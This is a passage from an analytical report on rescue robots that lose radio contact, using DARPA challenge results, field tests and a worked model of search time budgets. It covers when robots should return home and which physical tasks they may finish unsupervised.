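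Frequent trips also made more work for the supervisor. Between the 10th and 15th minutes, one robot sent 30 carbon dioxide reports because the team had set its gas alarm to half the concentration DARPA had specified. The supervisor had to sort through them while directing the other robots, and the team scored nothing between the 15th and 33rd minutes.

CERBERUS had eight relay nodes but put down only three. The team says this was because the supervisor could rely on the robots to come back and was too busy to choose places for the nodes. Time budgets partly replaced the radio network, though the team thought more nodes would have brought in reports sooner.

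These are the results for the four walking robots:

| Robot | Minutes in the course | Share of that time operating | Distance (m) | Finds that scored | Autonomous time spent exploring | Autonomous time spent going home or recovering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal 1 | 57 | 31% | 240 | 8 | 75% | 21% |
| ANYmal 2 | 60 | 69% | 687 | 8 | 61% | 14% |
| ANYmal 3 | 47 | 34% | 311 | 1 | 53% | 27% |
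| ANYmal 4 | 50 | 58% | 500 | 6 | 81% | 19% |

The robots spent the rest of their autonomous time moving to new areas to explore. Together they were in the course for 214 minutes but operated for only about 104. None fell. The number of finds did not depend much on the distance walked, since ANYmal 1 scored as many as ANYmal 2 after walking about a third as far.

### One fault, with and without a link

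ANYmal 1 operated for so little of its time because it got stuck out of contact. It was heading for a new area in the tunnel section when one of DARPA's moving obstacles blocked its path. It tried for a while to get through, then began to retrace its steps, but the obstacle blocked that too. Only the supervisor could cancel a retrace, and there was no signal in that part of the tunnel. The supervisor did not realise that the robot was stuck but still working, and it stayed there for the rest of the run.

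ANYmal 4 had a similar problem in the urban section, where an obstacle blocked it as it retraced its path. But this robot was in radio range, so the supervisor cancelled the retrace and sent it to explore elsewhere. It went on to operate for 58% of its time in the course.

This is the clearest evidence from the challenge of how much a communications link helps a robot that can already drive itself. ANYmal 1 needed only one short command, and it would not have needed that if its software had limited how long it tried to retrace its path and then let it look for another way out.

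The eight finds from ANYmal 1 counted because they had reached the base before the robot got stuck. If the team had sent it on a single long trip, they might have lost them all.

Limits on area matter as well as limits on time. With 18 minutes left, the team launched a small drone to search the upper part of the cave, but it flew up inside the staging area because the software could not mark a three-dimensional no-go zone there. A safety pilot landed it by hand, which would have been impossible out of radio range.

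### How other teams limited their robots

Team CSIRO Data61, led by Australia's national science agency, made going back to exchange data one of its robots' tasks. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* that a robot with data to send or receive drove towards the base until it had finished. Robots also swapped data whenever they met, so one could deliver another's maps and finds. Any robot could take over a passage that another had left unexplored. If a robot failed after meeting a teammate, the team lost only what that robot had found since the meeting.

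Team MARBLE's software scored each possible action and chose the one with the highest score. Searching always earned points. Going home earned points if the robot had heard nothing from the base for three seconds, and more if it had finds to report. Biggie and colleagues do not give the weights used in the final. Suppose, for illustration, that searching is worth 3 points, staying in contact 1 and reporting finds 3. A robot that is out of contact with nothing to report scores 3 for searching and 1 for going home, so it keeps searching. Once it has finds to report, going home scores 4 and the robot turns back.

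MARBLE's rule sent a robot back to report when it had three unreported finds, or five minutes after the first. A find counted as unreported until its picture reached the base. MARBLE's clock started at the first find, whereas the CERBERUS clock started when the supervisor assigned the task. Under MARBLE's rule, the base hears about finds quickly, but a robot that finds nothing may stay away for a long time. In a real rescue, finding a single survivor should be enough to send the robot back at once.

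Team CoSTAR, which built the NeBula system, also designed its robots to work without communication. Besides the ten-minute rule, *An Addendum to NeBula* describes a behaviour that sent the robots back to the radio network or to a meeting point to exchange data.

A slow, long-range radio can shorten the time a robot is completely cut off. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (Rouček, Pecka and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Czech and Canadian team CTU-CRAS-NORLAB extended a low-rate network by having its wheeled robot drop relay nodes. Every type of robot in the fleet could use this network, and the six-legged crawlers had no other radio. The robots processed most of their sensor data on board and sent only what the supervisor needed.

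If the crew could order the robot home over a network like this, they could set a longer time budget and cut it short if, for example, the building began to shift. The robot would still need a budget in case it also went out of range of the slow network.

### Why the scores do not show which rule was best

| Team | Score out of 40 | When its robots headed back |
|---|---|---|
| CERBERUS | 23 | On losing contact, unless they had a time budget |
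| CSIRO Data61 | 23 | When they had data to exchange or a low battery |
| MARBLE | 18 | With three unreported finds, or five minutes after the first |
| CoSTAR | 13 | After more than ten minutes out of contact |

CERBERUS and CSIRO tied, although their robots followed quite different rules for coming back. CERBERUS won the tiebreak because it scored its last point with more than a minute left, and CSIRO scored its last with 30 seconds left. Of the other teams, Explorer scored 17 points, CTU-CRAS-NORLAB 7, and Coordinated Robotics and Robotika 2 each.

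The teams also differed in their robots, sensors, mapping software, radio networks and supervisors, and each had only one run that counted. Coordinated Robotics and Robotika funded themselves, while DARPA funded the other six.

MARBLE's results show that a score may depend little on the lost-link rule. The team missed 22 of the 40 objects. Its robots never reached 15 of them because of narrow passages, slippery rock and stairs they could not descend. They passed six more without reporting them, and the team reported one in the wrong place. Three of the six unreported objects were in places where the robots could not send pictures to the supervisor, who might otherwise have spotted them. By this count, a better link or a better rule for returning would have gained MARBLE at most about three points in the areas it explored.

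A link was still useful for other reasons. MARBLE's robots were in contact across most of the area they explored. The supervisor drove one for ten minutes through fog that its software could not handle. The robot then explored by itself again, and the team scored six objects in that area. The team scored two more after four minutes of steering another robot through a narrow cave passage. Remote driving therefore led to eight of the team's 18 points. The supervisor also tried to drive a robot down some stairs but failed because the link kept dropping out.

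CERBERUS came closest to testing the rule itself, in two 30-minute practice runs with 20 objects each. On the first day, the robot that was free to leave radio range caught a foot in a railway track and shut down, and the team scored 7. On the second day, with every robot kept in range, the team explored less new ground and scored 6. But DARPA had rearranged the course overnight, and the team had changed its mix of robots and part of its planning software, so the one-point difference is very weak evidence about the rule.

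### What a missing robot costs

When a robot doesn't come back, the crew loses its remaining working time as well as its unreported finds. MARBLE lost two of its four robots within three minutes of each other. One had a hardware fault, and the other slipped on a rock, fell and lost track of its position. The share of the fleet's time in use dropped from 92% to 73%. The fallen robot could not right itself, so a rule requiring it to return would have made no difference.

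The crew also cannot tell why a robot is overdue. The CERBERUS supervisor did not know that ANYmal 1 was stuck, and in a real building someone would have to decide whether to send a second robot after it. With a time budget, the crew at least knows when to suspect a problem. If a robot with a ten-minute budget has been gone for 20 minutes, something has probably delayed it. Without a time limit, a long absence would not give the crew this warning.

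When a robot fails to return, the information it gathered can be a greater loss than the robot itself. Suppose a robot finds a survivor in its second minute out of contact and gets stuck in the ninth. If it was set to return only when its time budget expired, the crew never learns about the survivor. If it turns back at the first sighting, the crew probably learns about the survivor before the robot could get stuck. The time budget therefore works best as an upper limit, with an instruction to return earlier if the robot finds someone.

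### Sixteen missions with and without an operator's help

The contest could not show how well the same robots would do without a person directing them, so Robinson and colleagues tested this with CSIRO's system. They first reviewed four 60-minute runs that the team had staged in Queensland caves after DARPA cancelled its cave round. The operators had steered the robots by hand for less than nine minutes in total, and each run scored four points, which suggested that the robots might manage alone.

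The researchers then ran 12 new missions of 30 minutes each at a test site in Brisbane. They used three layouts with 16 objects each, and a team of three or four tracked and four-legged robots. Two experienced operators each ran every layout twice. On the first attempt they could direct the robots as they liked. On the second they could only start the robots and confirm the objects the robots reported.

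With an operator directing them, the robots found 90 of 96 objects. The paper gives 81 for the robots on their own, but the lists for the individual missions add up to 79 found and reported in time. The other two seem to be objects that came in just after the 30 minutes were up. These are the figures from the lists:

| Layout and operator | Objects found with an operator directing | Objects found without |
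|---|---|---|
| Layout 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Layout 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Layout 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Layout 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Layout 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Layout 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |

Seven of the 11 objects separating the two totals come from one pair of runs, in which a narrow gap kept the unaided robots out of part of the course. Three of the six pairs showed no difference. The operator seems to have helped little on ordinary runs but a great deal when the robots got stuck, much as the CERBERUS supervisor helped ANYmal 4.

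Directed robots also covered more ground, 17,714 square metres against 15,937, and found their first object 38 seconds sooner on average. But operators took longer to deal with finds when they were directing the robots. A find waited an average of 1 minute 43 seconds before the operator looked at it, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when the operator only had reports to check. Submitting it then took another 1 minute 41 seconds, compared with 31 seconds. The rules may explain part of that gap, because operators could correct a find's position only when they were directing the robots.

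Watching the robots work alone raised the operators' trust in them. Both said they would step in less often in future, and one recalled an earlier cave run in which operators had intervened unnecessarily and rolled the robots over. They reported much less mental effort in the hands-off runs, though one found it frustrating to watch mistakes without being able to correct them. Even with their expertise and a live map, they couldn't always tell why a robot had chosen its route, so a crew with no link will have little chance of guessing where a robot has gone.

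The study did not test robots that had lost contact. The researchers had placed radio nodes around the course beforehand, so the robots could usually report their finds immediately. A robot searching out of range would have had to spend part of its 30 minutes travelling back to report. People also followed each robot, ready to stop it before it damaged something, and one operator admitted leaving that concern to them. The same robots would therefore probably do worse out of contact than the hands-off results suggest.

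Each operator also did the hands-off run second, on a layout they had just seen. This probably had little effect on the robots' choices, but it could have helped the operators check the reports faster. The study had only two operators, both with about 100 earlier runs, so it doesn't show how an ordinary fire crew would do.

### What has changed since the challenge

Emergency crews have been slower than contest teams to let robots search alone. The crew at the German chemical plant and the German nuclear industry's response team both steered their robots by hand. Research has continued, including cave simulations by Achey and colleagues, but a simulation cannot show how often a real robot gets stuck.

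The planners that CERBERUS and MARBLE used favoured routes that would reveal the most unmapped space. The CERBERUS team noted that its software did not explicitly use information about what objects were, such as whether something was a door or a staircase. In the Brisbane tests, this kind of planning sometimes drew robots towards large open areas outdoors, and on one run they searched minor corners while missing a whole section of the tunnel. An operator with a working link to the robots would have redirected them.

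Vision-language models, which are trained on pictures and text together, could give the robot some of that judgement on board. They compare each camera view with a description of the target, such as an injured person, and rank the openings by how promising they look. A language model can also turn a spoken request into a list of places to check. Researchers first tried such methods mostly in simulated homes and ordinary offices. A ranking based on where people usually are could mislead a robot after an earthquake, when people may have run for the stairs or be lying under a fallen ceiling.

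A model that runs on a remote server, like the one Liu and colleagues used, cannot guide the robot once the link fails and the robot has carried out its last batch of instructions. To search out of contact, a robot therefore needs a model small enough to run on its own computer, or an ordinary planner to fall back on.

The results from Louisville and Brisbane do not show how a model-guided robot would behave over 20 unsupervised minutes, but the design of the CERBERUS robots suggests a way to limit the damage from a bad choice. One planner proposed where to explore, and another checked whether the robot could safely walk there. When the first planner repeatedly chose a gap between two traffic cones that was too narrow, the second rejected it each time, so the robot lost time but did not get stuck.

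A language or vision-language model could take over the first planner's job while the second planner keeps its veto. The time budget and the geofence should also run as separate, simple programs that the model cannot change. If the model keeps choosing a place that the robot cannot reach, the software should remove that place from the list, which the CERBERUS planners could not do.

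## Letting the robot go on with physical work

A robot searching out of contact can usually turn round after a wrong choice, but one that is turning a valve, cutting a wall or shifting rubble may be unable to undo its mistake. It could flood a room, bring debris down on someone, or stop with its hand still clamped round the valve. Driving back to regain contact would not fix any of these problems.

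### Mistakes that a robot cannot undo

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a set of test tasks for robots that learn by trial and error, covers five kinds of irreversible mistake: pushing an object out of reach, overloading a joint until it burns out, dropping an item into a gap that neither of two arms can reach, scattering loose material too widely to gather up, and doing things in the wrong order, such as taping a box shut before filling it.

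In a disaster, the equivalents might be a drill lost down a stairwell, an arm ruined on a seized valve, or a valve opened before anyone has closed another further along the pipe. Reversibility is a matter of degree in the tests, where the tape on the box ranges from easy to peel to permanent. Opening a valve falls somewhere in between, because the robot can close it again but cannot recover gas that has escaped.

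Physical work has no real equivalent of retracing a route. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on the physical world, gives the example of a vial whose cap slips while a robot is handling it. The arm can return to its earlier position, but the cap may have moved and its thread may be half undone.

Hazards outside the task can also cause damage. At the German chemical plant, the crew fixed the tool firmly to the robot's gripper because the shock of a dropped tool could have made the reactor explode. Lichtenfeld and colleagues also describe rehearsals in another building on a similar valve, 1.5 metres up and a metre away. The robot could reach the valve by raising itself on its flippers, but it might have tipped over. A robot working alone would allow for such hazards only if somebody had already found them and written them into its instructions.

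### Eight tasks in an hour

Much of the public evidence on robots doing physical work over a poor link comes from the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which DARPA began in 2012 in response to Fukushima. *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) 10 Years of Lessons Learned Put into Action* (Pippine, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) describes its two public events. Trials in Florida in December 2013 helped DARPA decide which teams to fund. In the final, in California in June 2015, 23 teams competed for a first prize of $2 million.

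Each robot had an hour to drive a car, get out of it, open a door and go through, turn a valve full circle, cut a hole in a wall with a power tool, cross rubble or rough ground, and climb stairs. There was also a surprise task, which was to pull down a lever on one day and move a plug from one socket to another on the next.

Only three teams completed all eight tasks in the DARPA Robotics Challenge finals, and more than a handful completed none, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA Challenge Lessons Feed New Projects*. South Korea's KAIST won in 44 minutes 28 seconds, Crowe (2015) reported in *DRC-Hubo Humanoid Dominates DARPA Finals*. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) came second in 50 minutes 26 seconds, and Carnegie Mellon University's Tartan Rescue came third.

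The University of Bonn's NimbRo team, the later winner of the XPRIZE contest for remotely operated robots, came fourth. It completed seven tasks in 34 minutes. Schwarz, Rodehutskors and colleagues (2018), in *NimbRo Rescue*, estimated from videos how long the top five teams spent on each task in their better run:

| Team | Door (seconds) | Valve (seconds) | Wall (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | 70 | 42 | 612 |
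| IHMC | 142 | 197 | 624 |
| Tartan Rescue | 524 | 55 | 813 |
| NimbRo | 103 | 151 | 742 |
| RoboSimian | 126 | 86 | 798 |

Each of these jobs took longer than the longest planned gap in the video. Cutting the wall took at least ten minutes, so a robot could easily lose contact partway through.

### A slow channel that stayed open

IWL's *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals* explains the link rules. IWL supplied the equipment that imitated a failing network. While a robot was driving, leaving the car, opening the door or climbing the stairs, it could send data without interruption over a one-way channel at up to 300 megabits a second. Inside the mock building, the channel opened for only one second at a time, between blackouts of up to 30 seconds on a schedule that the teams did not know. The blackouts became shorter on average during the run and stopped after 45 minutes.

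A separate two-way channel stayed open throughout, at 9,600 bits a second. A message and its reply typically took 1.25 seconds. This channel would have needed more than eight and a half hours to carry what one burst could deliver in a second.

Commands could always get through, though slowly, so an operator who had seen no clear picture for 20 seconds could still tell the robot to stop. The contest was designed to test robots under poor supervision, not under a complete loss of contact, so its scores cannot show how well any of them would have finished a job alone.

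Teams found several ways to get data through during the bursts. Some made a complete set of pictures and scans small enough to send in a third of a second, then sent it three times a second so that at least one copy would fit into any burst. Others sent small test messages until one got through, then used the slow channel to tell the robot to start sending. NimbRo put a computer at the robot's end of the restricted link to store the latest data and send it continuously at 200 megabits a second.

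NimbRo also made good use of the slow channel. Once a second, the operators received a picture of 160 by 120 pixels, the positions of the robot's joints, and up to 125 points outlining its hand and nearby objects. Each package averaged about 7,600 bits. Eight of those bits gave the loudness of the sound at the robot's right hand, so the operators could tell whether the cutting tool was running.

IWL reports that the more successful robots tended to send the least data, and interprets this as a sign that they had more autonomy. That is plausible, but good compression or a practised operator would also have reduced the amount of data sent.

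Two teams lost contact completely, by accident. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues report that their own team, WPI-CMU, lost its link for at least six minutes on the second day. Its robot was standing in front of the stairs, and the team lost only time. They understand that Tartan Rescue's robot, CHIMP, lost contact during several tasks that day, including the drive, and crashed the car.

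Both robots could have had a fallback policy. Atkeson and colleagues write that CHIMP could easily have stopped by itself, and that their own team could easily have programmed actions for an unexpected loss but had planned only for the conditions in the rules. The different outcomes show how much depends on what the robot is doing when the link fails, since a robot can wait six minutes while standing on a flat floor but not while driving a car.

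### How people and robots shared the work

*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) describes IHMC's 2015 run as "scrupulous direct teleoperation". Atkeson and colleagues say that no robot in the contest was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous. The two descriptions are compatible, because the humanoids balanced and planned their own footsteps while people chose what to do and corrected the plans.

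IHMC's operator handled the valve by laying a virtual valve over the robot's laser scan and running a prepared series of hand movements one at a time. Calvert, the team's co-pilot, notes that lining up objects by eye slowed the runs because the operator had to wait through several blackouts. If a job needs eight fresh pictures and each takes up to 30 seconds to arrive, the robot could spend four minutes waiting. Approving more work at a time would shorten the wait but give the operator fewer chances to catch an error.

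Other teams divided the work in similar ways. According to The Robot Report, IHMC used a sliding scale of autonomy, with a person taking over when the robot was stuck or heading for trouble, and Tartan Rescue did much the same. KAIST built vision software into its solutions for the tasks. In most teams a person pointed out an object, and in many of those teams the robot then worked out its exact position and size. *From Autonomy to Cooperative Traded Control of Humanoid Manipulation Tasks* (Phillips-Grafflin, Suay and colleagues, 2015) describes a system for the valve task in which a team of operators and the robot traded control.

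NimbRo relied most on people. Two main operators controlled the upper and lower body of its robot, Momaro, and seven others helped them. One helper marked the valve's position and then triggered a series of prepared movements in which the hand opened, moved to the valve, gripped the rim and turned it. The operators checked the alignment through a camera in the hand. The hand could turn only 286 degrees, so it had to let go and grip again to complete a full turn. On the first day a fingertip slipped into the valve, and the robot damaged the fingertip while pulling the hand away.

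To cut the wall, NimbRo chose a tool that stayed on after one press and switched itself off after five minutes, because the alternative required the robot to keep squeezing a trigger. This was a sensible choice in the contest, where operators supervised the robot, but a robot that lost its link would have been left holding a running cutter for up to five minutes. With the other tool, a fallback policy could have stopped the blade by relaxing one finger.

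Momaro was not square to the wall when it began its prepared cutting movement, and the cut missed some of the marked area. The operators saw this and manually moved the arm upwards, which broke out the remaining piece. A robot working alone would probably have completed the movement and recorded the job as done.

### Errors by operators and by robots

Atkeson and colleagues relied on the teams' voluntary reports of what had gone wrong and why, and also watched videos of the runs. Teams may leave things out of such reports, but they have little reason to invent their own mistakes, so the finding that the top six all made major operator errors is fairly credible. Each of those errors led to a fall, a restart with human help, a long delay or a failed task. NimbRo, for example, triggered the wrong movement while its robot was getting out of the car on the second day. The CERBERUS team also found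 that its supervisor made a significant share of the mistakes in the first two rounds of the Subterranean Challenge.

Atkeson and colleagues attribute the robots' good performance, as well as many of their failures, to the operators, so robots would not necessarily do better without them. The robots also coped badly with small changes. A drill bit slightly longer than the one used in practice caused problems for KAIST, and a Japanese team's robot fell after misjudging the level of the ground by four centimetres. A scripted robot out of contact could not work round surprises like these, as an operator often could.

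Small risks add up quickly over a series of tasks. *Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response with a Humanoid Robot* (2017) reports that a team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition succeeded more than 80% of the time on every task in practice. If the rate were exactly 80% and the tasks were independent, the robot would complete all eight only about 17% of the time. The robot fell twice on the first day. On the second, the team deliberately went slowly and completed every task. Its co-pilot kept a checklist of past mistakes, and the team's data showed that this prevented many failures. Even so, the team concluded that such robots were not ready for real disasters.

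WPI-CMU's software automatically froze the robot when it was about to push itself over. The software judged this by estimating the forces between the robot and its surroundings. During the wall task, the robot froze after nearly toppling itself with the drill, and an operator then moved it back to a balanced position. The freeze prevented several falls in practice and in the contest.

The method worked because an operator could reach the robot afterwards. If a robot freezes when it loses contact, it can stay upright but leave its tool stuck in the wall. It must also be able to hold its position while frozen. Momaro's motors overheated quickly when it stood on stairs with one leg raised, so a delay mid-step could have made it fall. NimbRo skipped the stairs on the first day for this reason, although it had 26 minutes left.

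Atkeson and colleagues conclude that "humans rescuing robots is not acceptable" and that a robot needing such help is useless in a disaster. By their standard, among the teams that attempted every task, only WPI-CMU and CHIMP would have been useful over the two days, and neither could have dealt with Fukushima. This standard favours the researchers' own team. It is also too strict for surveys, because Quince sent back valuable readings before TEPCO lost it. It suits physical work better, because a robot that fails halfway can leave the crew with a half-open valve as well as a stranded machine.

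### CENTAURO's tests at the German nuclear response team

The European CENTAURO project built a robot with two arms and four legs ending in wheels, and tested it at the site of KHG, the German nuclear emergency team. *Flexible Disaster Response of Tomorrow* (Klamt, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) reports the results. The operators sat in a separate room and had not practised the tasks. A neutral referee rated how fully the robot met each goal, and the team could count the best of three attempts.

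With people in control, the robot scored 100% on most tasks, including connecting a fire hose and unlocking and passing through a door. It scored 75% on each of the two autonomous tasks. In one, it planned a route around debris and began to climb a short staircase, then lost its balance. The planner's model of the robot left out recent changes such as the battery, so its centre of mass was wrong. In the other, the robot found an unfamiliar power drill and picked it up with both hands in 46 seconds. One hand was slightly out of place and failed to switch the drill on. The robot put the drill down, then touched it again, and the drill fell.

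Those ratings are for a robot's best attempt, so they are weak evidence of how often it would succeed. But an unsupervised robot could easily miss such faults. A robot that did not check for the sound or vibration of a running drill might have pressed a stopped drill against the wall.

The valve task shows that people can also misjudge when a job is complete. The operators turned the valve 360 degrees in each direction, thinking that was enough. The referee wanted it fully opened and fully closed, and gave them 60%. A robot out of contact cannot get clarification from its operators, so its instructions need an end point it can measure.

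CENTAURO's operators could also check a plan before the robot carried it out. Before an autonomous grasp, the software showed the planned movement to an operator for approval. For harder problems, the operators could freeze the real robot, try different methods on a simulated copy, and then carry out the best one on the real robot. They used the simulation to work out how to cross a 50-centimetre gap.

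### Physical work since the contests

Robots have become much faster at such tasks. Calvert reports that Alex, IHMC's 2026 humanoid, can automatically open a door and walk through it, or sort objects between tables, in tens of seconds. The software runs on the robot, so it can keep going without a link to the operator. The software also breaks each task into steps that an operator can inspect and change while the robot is working.

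Calvert also compares other door-opening robots, including a wheeled one that carried items and messages through closed doors and in lifts at a care home for elderly people and a university building. It completed 88.6% of 79 runs at one site and 80% of 40 at the other, so about one run in seven failed overall. These results are probably the best guide to unsupervised work among people, although the buildings were intact.

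DoorMan, a 2025 control program for humanoid robots, succeeded in 83% of attempts to open three types of door and took an average of 15.4 seconds. It was faster than expert operators controlling the same robot. But it runs on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, so the robot cannot continue if it loses contact with that computer.

Small differences between a robot's training simulation and the real world still cause failures. In a 2024 study, a four-legged robot went through a door in 38 of 40 attempts. In the other two, it caught on a protruding part of the doorway that the simulation had left out. Real damage, such as the blown-in door that stopped Quince at Fukushima, is much harder to allow for.

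People still mostly handle valves, as they did at the German chemical plant. In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), operators on a simulated nuclear mission steered a drone to find the radiation source and a ground robot to shut it off by turning a valve, though a study of operator interfaces would naturally be set up that way.

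### What a robot may finish alone

This record supports letting a robot that loses contact during physical work finish only the step it is on, and only if the crew approved that step in advance. It must then stop. The step should be reversible, or at least leave a result the crew can accept if nothing more happens for hours.

The step should also end at a natural stopping point, where the robot can wait without holding up a load, overheating a motor or blocking the way. Some jobs have better stopping points than others:

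| Job | What the robot can undo | Where it can stop | Where it must not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting down a relay node | Nearly everything | Node on the floor | Node in mid-air |
| Opening a door | The door's position, but not the spread of smoke or gas | Handle released, robot clear of the doorway | In the doorway |
| Turning a valve | The handle's position, but not what flowed through | Hand open, between grips | Hand clamped to the handle |
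| Cutting a wall | Nothing | Tool off and out of the wall | Tool running in the wall |
| Moving rubble | Very little, because the pile may shift | Piece set down, arm clear | Piece lifted or still supporting others |

On this basis, a robot that has lost contact could set down a relay node and could often open a door. It could cut only if it had a fallback that always withdraws the tool and switches it off. It should normally wait for an operator before moving rubble, because each piece may be holding up another.

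*Physical AI* recommends limits on force, travel, time and retries, chosen for the task. A robot that reaches one of these limits should stop or ask for help, and if it has lost contact it can only stop. With a force limit, a robot trying to turn a jammed valve stops before it breaks the handle or its own arm. It needs the limit even if it has identified the valve correctly, since the valve may have seized.

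The limit on retries matters most when the work is going badly. Suppose a robot grips a handle successfully in 80% of attempts, fails harmlessly in 15% and does lasting damage in 5%. Allowing up to three tries raises the chance of success to about 94% and the chance of damage to only about 6%. If an unexpected handle shape changes those figures to 20%, 70% and 10%, three tries raise the chance of damage from 10% to about 22%, and the robot still fails more often than not. A robot cannot easily tell which situation it is in, so a sensible limit is one retry, made only after the robot has changed something, such as its angle of approach.

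*LEAF* (2026), which studies whether robots controlled by AI agents notice and correct their own failures, includes a method that would suit a robot cut off from its operators. Before an action that is hard to undo, the robot makes a small, reversible test, such as pushing a short distance, and looks at the result. If the task allows an action only once, the robot must not use that action as the test. The robot also looks again after letting go of something, and it checks every goal before reporting success. Some jobs have no safe test. At the German reactor, even a gentle push might have been too much.

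A robot that has lost contact with its operators should never touch or move a casualty. Neither the DARPA final nor CENTAURO's tests at KHG involved touching a person, and the force needed to turn a stiff valve could break bones. The rule has to cover indirect contact as well, so the robot should not move a pile or cut a wall by itself unless the crew has ruled out anyone being under or behind it. If its sensors detect a person within reach of the arm, it should set down what it is holding, away from the person, and stop.

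Approval needs to cover the whole step, including its end point and limits. While the link still works, the operator should see the planned movement and confirm that the robot has found the right valve and that any earlier steps are complete. Approval should lapse if the robot has not started within a set time, because the scene may have changed.

For a hand like Momaro's, opening a valve by one full turn would take two grips, of 286 and 74 degrees. A crew could approve one grip at a time, with these rules for a lost link:

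1. If the hand has not yet touched the valve, withdraw the arm and hold.
2. If the hand is turning the valve, finish that grip unless the force reaches its limit.
3. Open the hand, withdraw the arm and take a picture of the valve.
4. Record how far the valve turned and the highest force, then hold without starting another grip.

If a partly open valve would be dangerous, the crew should approve both grips together or wait for a more reliable link. A force limit could still stop the robot partway, so the crew must have a plan for a valve stuck there. When contact returns, the robot should send the angle and the picture before anything else, so the operator can compare them with the valve before approving another turn.

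## Setting the limit: the lost robot against the unfinished mission

Opening a valve has natural stopping points, but searching a building has none, because there is always another room to check. A crew that lets its robot search out of contact therefore has to set a time limit. If the limit is too short, the robot turns back before it reaches the people it was sent to find, and if it is too long, the crew may lose the robot and everything it has recorded.

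A short calculation shows what the limit depends on. Its inputs are invented, so a crew could use the reasoning but not the answers.

### Wait or go back

Suppose a robot loses contact while carrying unsent data. D is the value of that data to the crew, and L is the cost of losing the robot, in the same units. If the robot heads back now, it has a chance s of reaching a signal. If it stays put, there is a chance r that contact returns, perhaps because the crew brings up a relay node. If the attempt fails, the crew loses both the robot and the data.

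value of going back = s·D − (1 − s)·L

value of waiting = r·D − (1 − r)·L

Waiting is better whenever r is greater than s. The value of the data and the robot doesn't affect this, because the crew risks losing both either way. When Quince's cable snapped, r was close to zero because TEPCO had no second robot ready to bring it a radio link. For a robot that has just passed behind a steel door while the crew sets up a relay outside, r may well be higher than s.

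The robot can also wait for a while and then go back. If there is a 30% chance that contact returns during a two-minute hold, and an 80% chance of getting back afterwards, the total chance of success is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 86%, compared with 80% for leaving at once. The hold stops being worthwhile if it lowers the chance of getting back below about 71%, which could happen if water is rising or the battery is nearly flat.

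### How long to search

Now suppose the robot searches for t more minutes, moving away from the signal, and then needs another t minutes to return to where it is now. It still has to make the journey home that it faced at the start. Let λ be the chance per minute of losing the robot and g the value of what it learns per minute. The chance of surviving the extra 2t minutes is e^(−2λt), so:

value of searching, then going back = s·e^(−2λt)·(D + L + gt) − L

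With t at zero, this is the value of going back now. A longer search adds to the amount in brackets but makes it less likely that the crew will ever get it. The two effects balance at:

best t = 1/(2λ) − (D + L)/g

If the answer is negative, the robot should turn back at once. With a 1% chance of loss per minute, a gain of 3 units per minute and D + L at 100, the best budget is 50 − 33, or about 17 minutes. If D + L rises to 150, the budget falls to zero.

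The table splits the 100 units into 40 for the data and 60 for the robot, and sets s at 90%.

| Minutes of searching | Chance that the robot gets back | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 30.0 |
| 5 | 81% | 33.7 |
| 10 | 74% | 35.8 |
| 17 | 64% | 36.7 |
| 30 | 49% | 33.8 |
| 60 | 27% | 15.9 |

The value barely changes near its maximum. Cutting the budget from 17 minutes to 10 lowers the value by less than one unit and raises the chance of seeing the robot again from 64% to 74%. A crew unsure of its numbers therefore loses little by setting the budget slightly below the best figure. These budgets, like CERBERUS's of 5 to 13 minutes, exclude the trip home, so a robot given 17 minutes will be away for well over half an hour.

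A robot holding a lot of unsent data should turn back sooner, because it has more to lose and gains no more from each extra minute it stays out. In this example, every 3 units of unsent data take a minute off the budget. If the robot finds a survivor, D may jump by hundreds, which would cut the budget to zero.

The same goes for a robot that people would risk themselves to fetch, because L must then include the danger to them as well as the price of the robot. If the crew decides beforehand that nobody will go in after it, and L falls from 60 to 20, the best budget rises from 17 minutes to 30.

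### A published model of the same choice

Kim, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *PRoID*, simulated teams of robots that explore a building and carry their maps back to a base. Each robot compares how much unsent map it would deliver per minute if it went home now with how much it would deliver per minute if it explored first, counting both the new map it expects to gain and the longer journey. In the simplest version, it goes home if leaving now gives the higher rate.

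That means comparing two rates. A robot with 60 units of unsent map and a 10-minute trip home would deliver 6 units a minute. If exploring adds only 3 a minute, it should go home. If the trip takes 30 minutes, it would deliver only 2 a minute and should keep exploring. Distance matters here because the robots go out again after reporting, so a long trip home leaves less time for exploring. It does not affect the budget in the illustration above, where the robot goes home only once.

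A second version, PRoID-Safe, multiplies each rate by the robot's chance of surviving the trip. Kim and colleagues tested both on five real floor plans. These figures show how much of the building reached the base map when robots could fail, at the milder of two failure settings:

| Rule | Two robots | Five robots |
|---|---|---|
| Go home every 300 time steps | 35.7% | 59.2% |
| Go home only at the end | 18.8% | 66.4% |
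| PRoID | 34.0% | 68.2% |
| PRoID-Safe | 42.8% | 71.4% |

Staying out until the end was disastrous for a team of two robots but reasonable for a team of five, because a bigger team can cope better with losing a robot. Most emergency crews will have one or two robots on site, so the first column is the most relevant to them.

### What the model assumes

The illustration assumes that the risk of loss is the same every minute, and the best budget depends heavily on that risk. It is 67 minutes at a risk of 0.5% a minute and zero at 1.5%. Nobody knows the risk in a damaged building that precisely. The 1% figure is at least plausible, since CERBERUS's four walking robots operated for about 104 minutes in the deciding run of the Subterranean Challenge and one of them got permanently stuck while out of contact. But a single event is weak evidence for a rate, and the true figure could be several times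 higher or lower.

Risk also changes during a mission as batteries drain, parts overheat and water rises. Kim and colleagues simulated this. At the milder setting, about 7% of robots fail in the first 200 time steps, while 22% of those still running at step 800 fail in the next 200. Where risk grows like this, later trips should be shorter than earlier ones.

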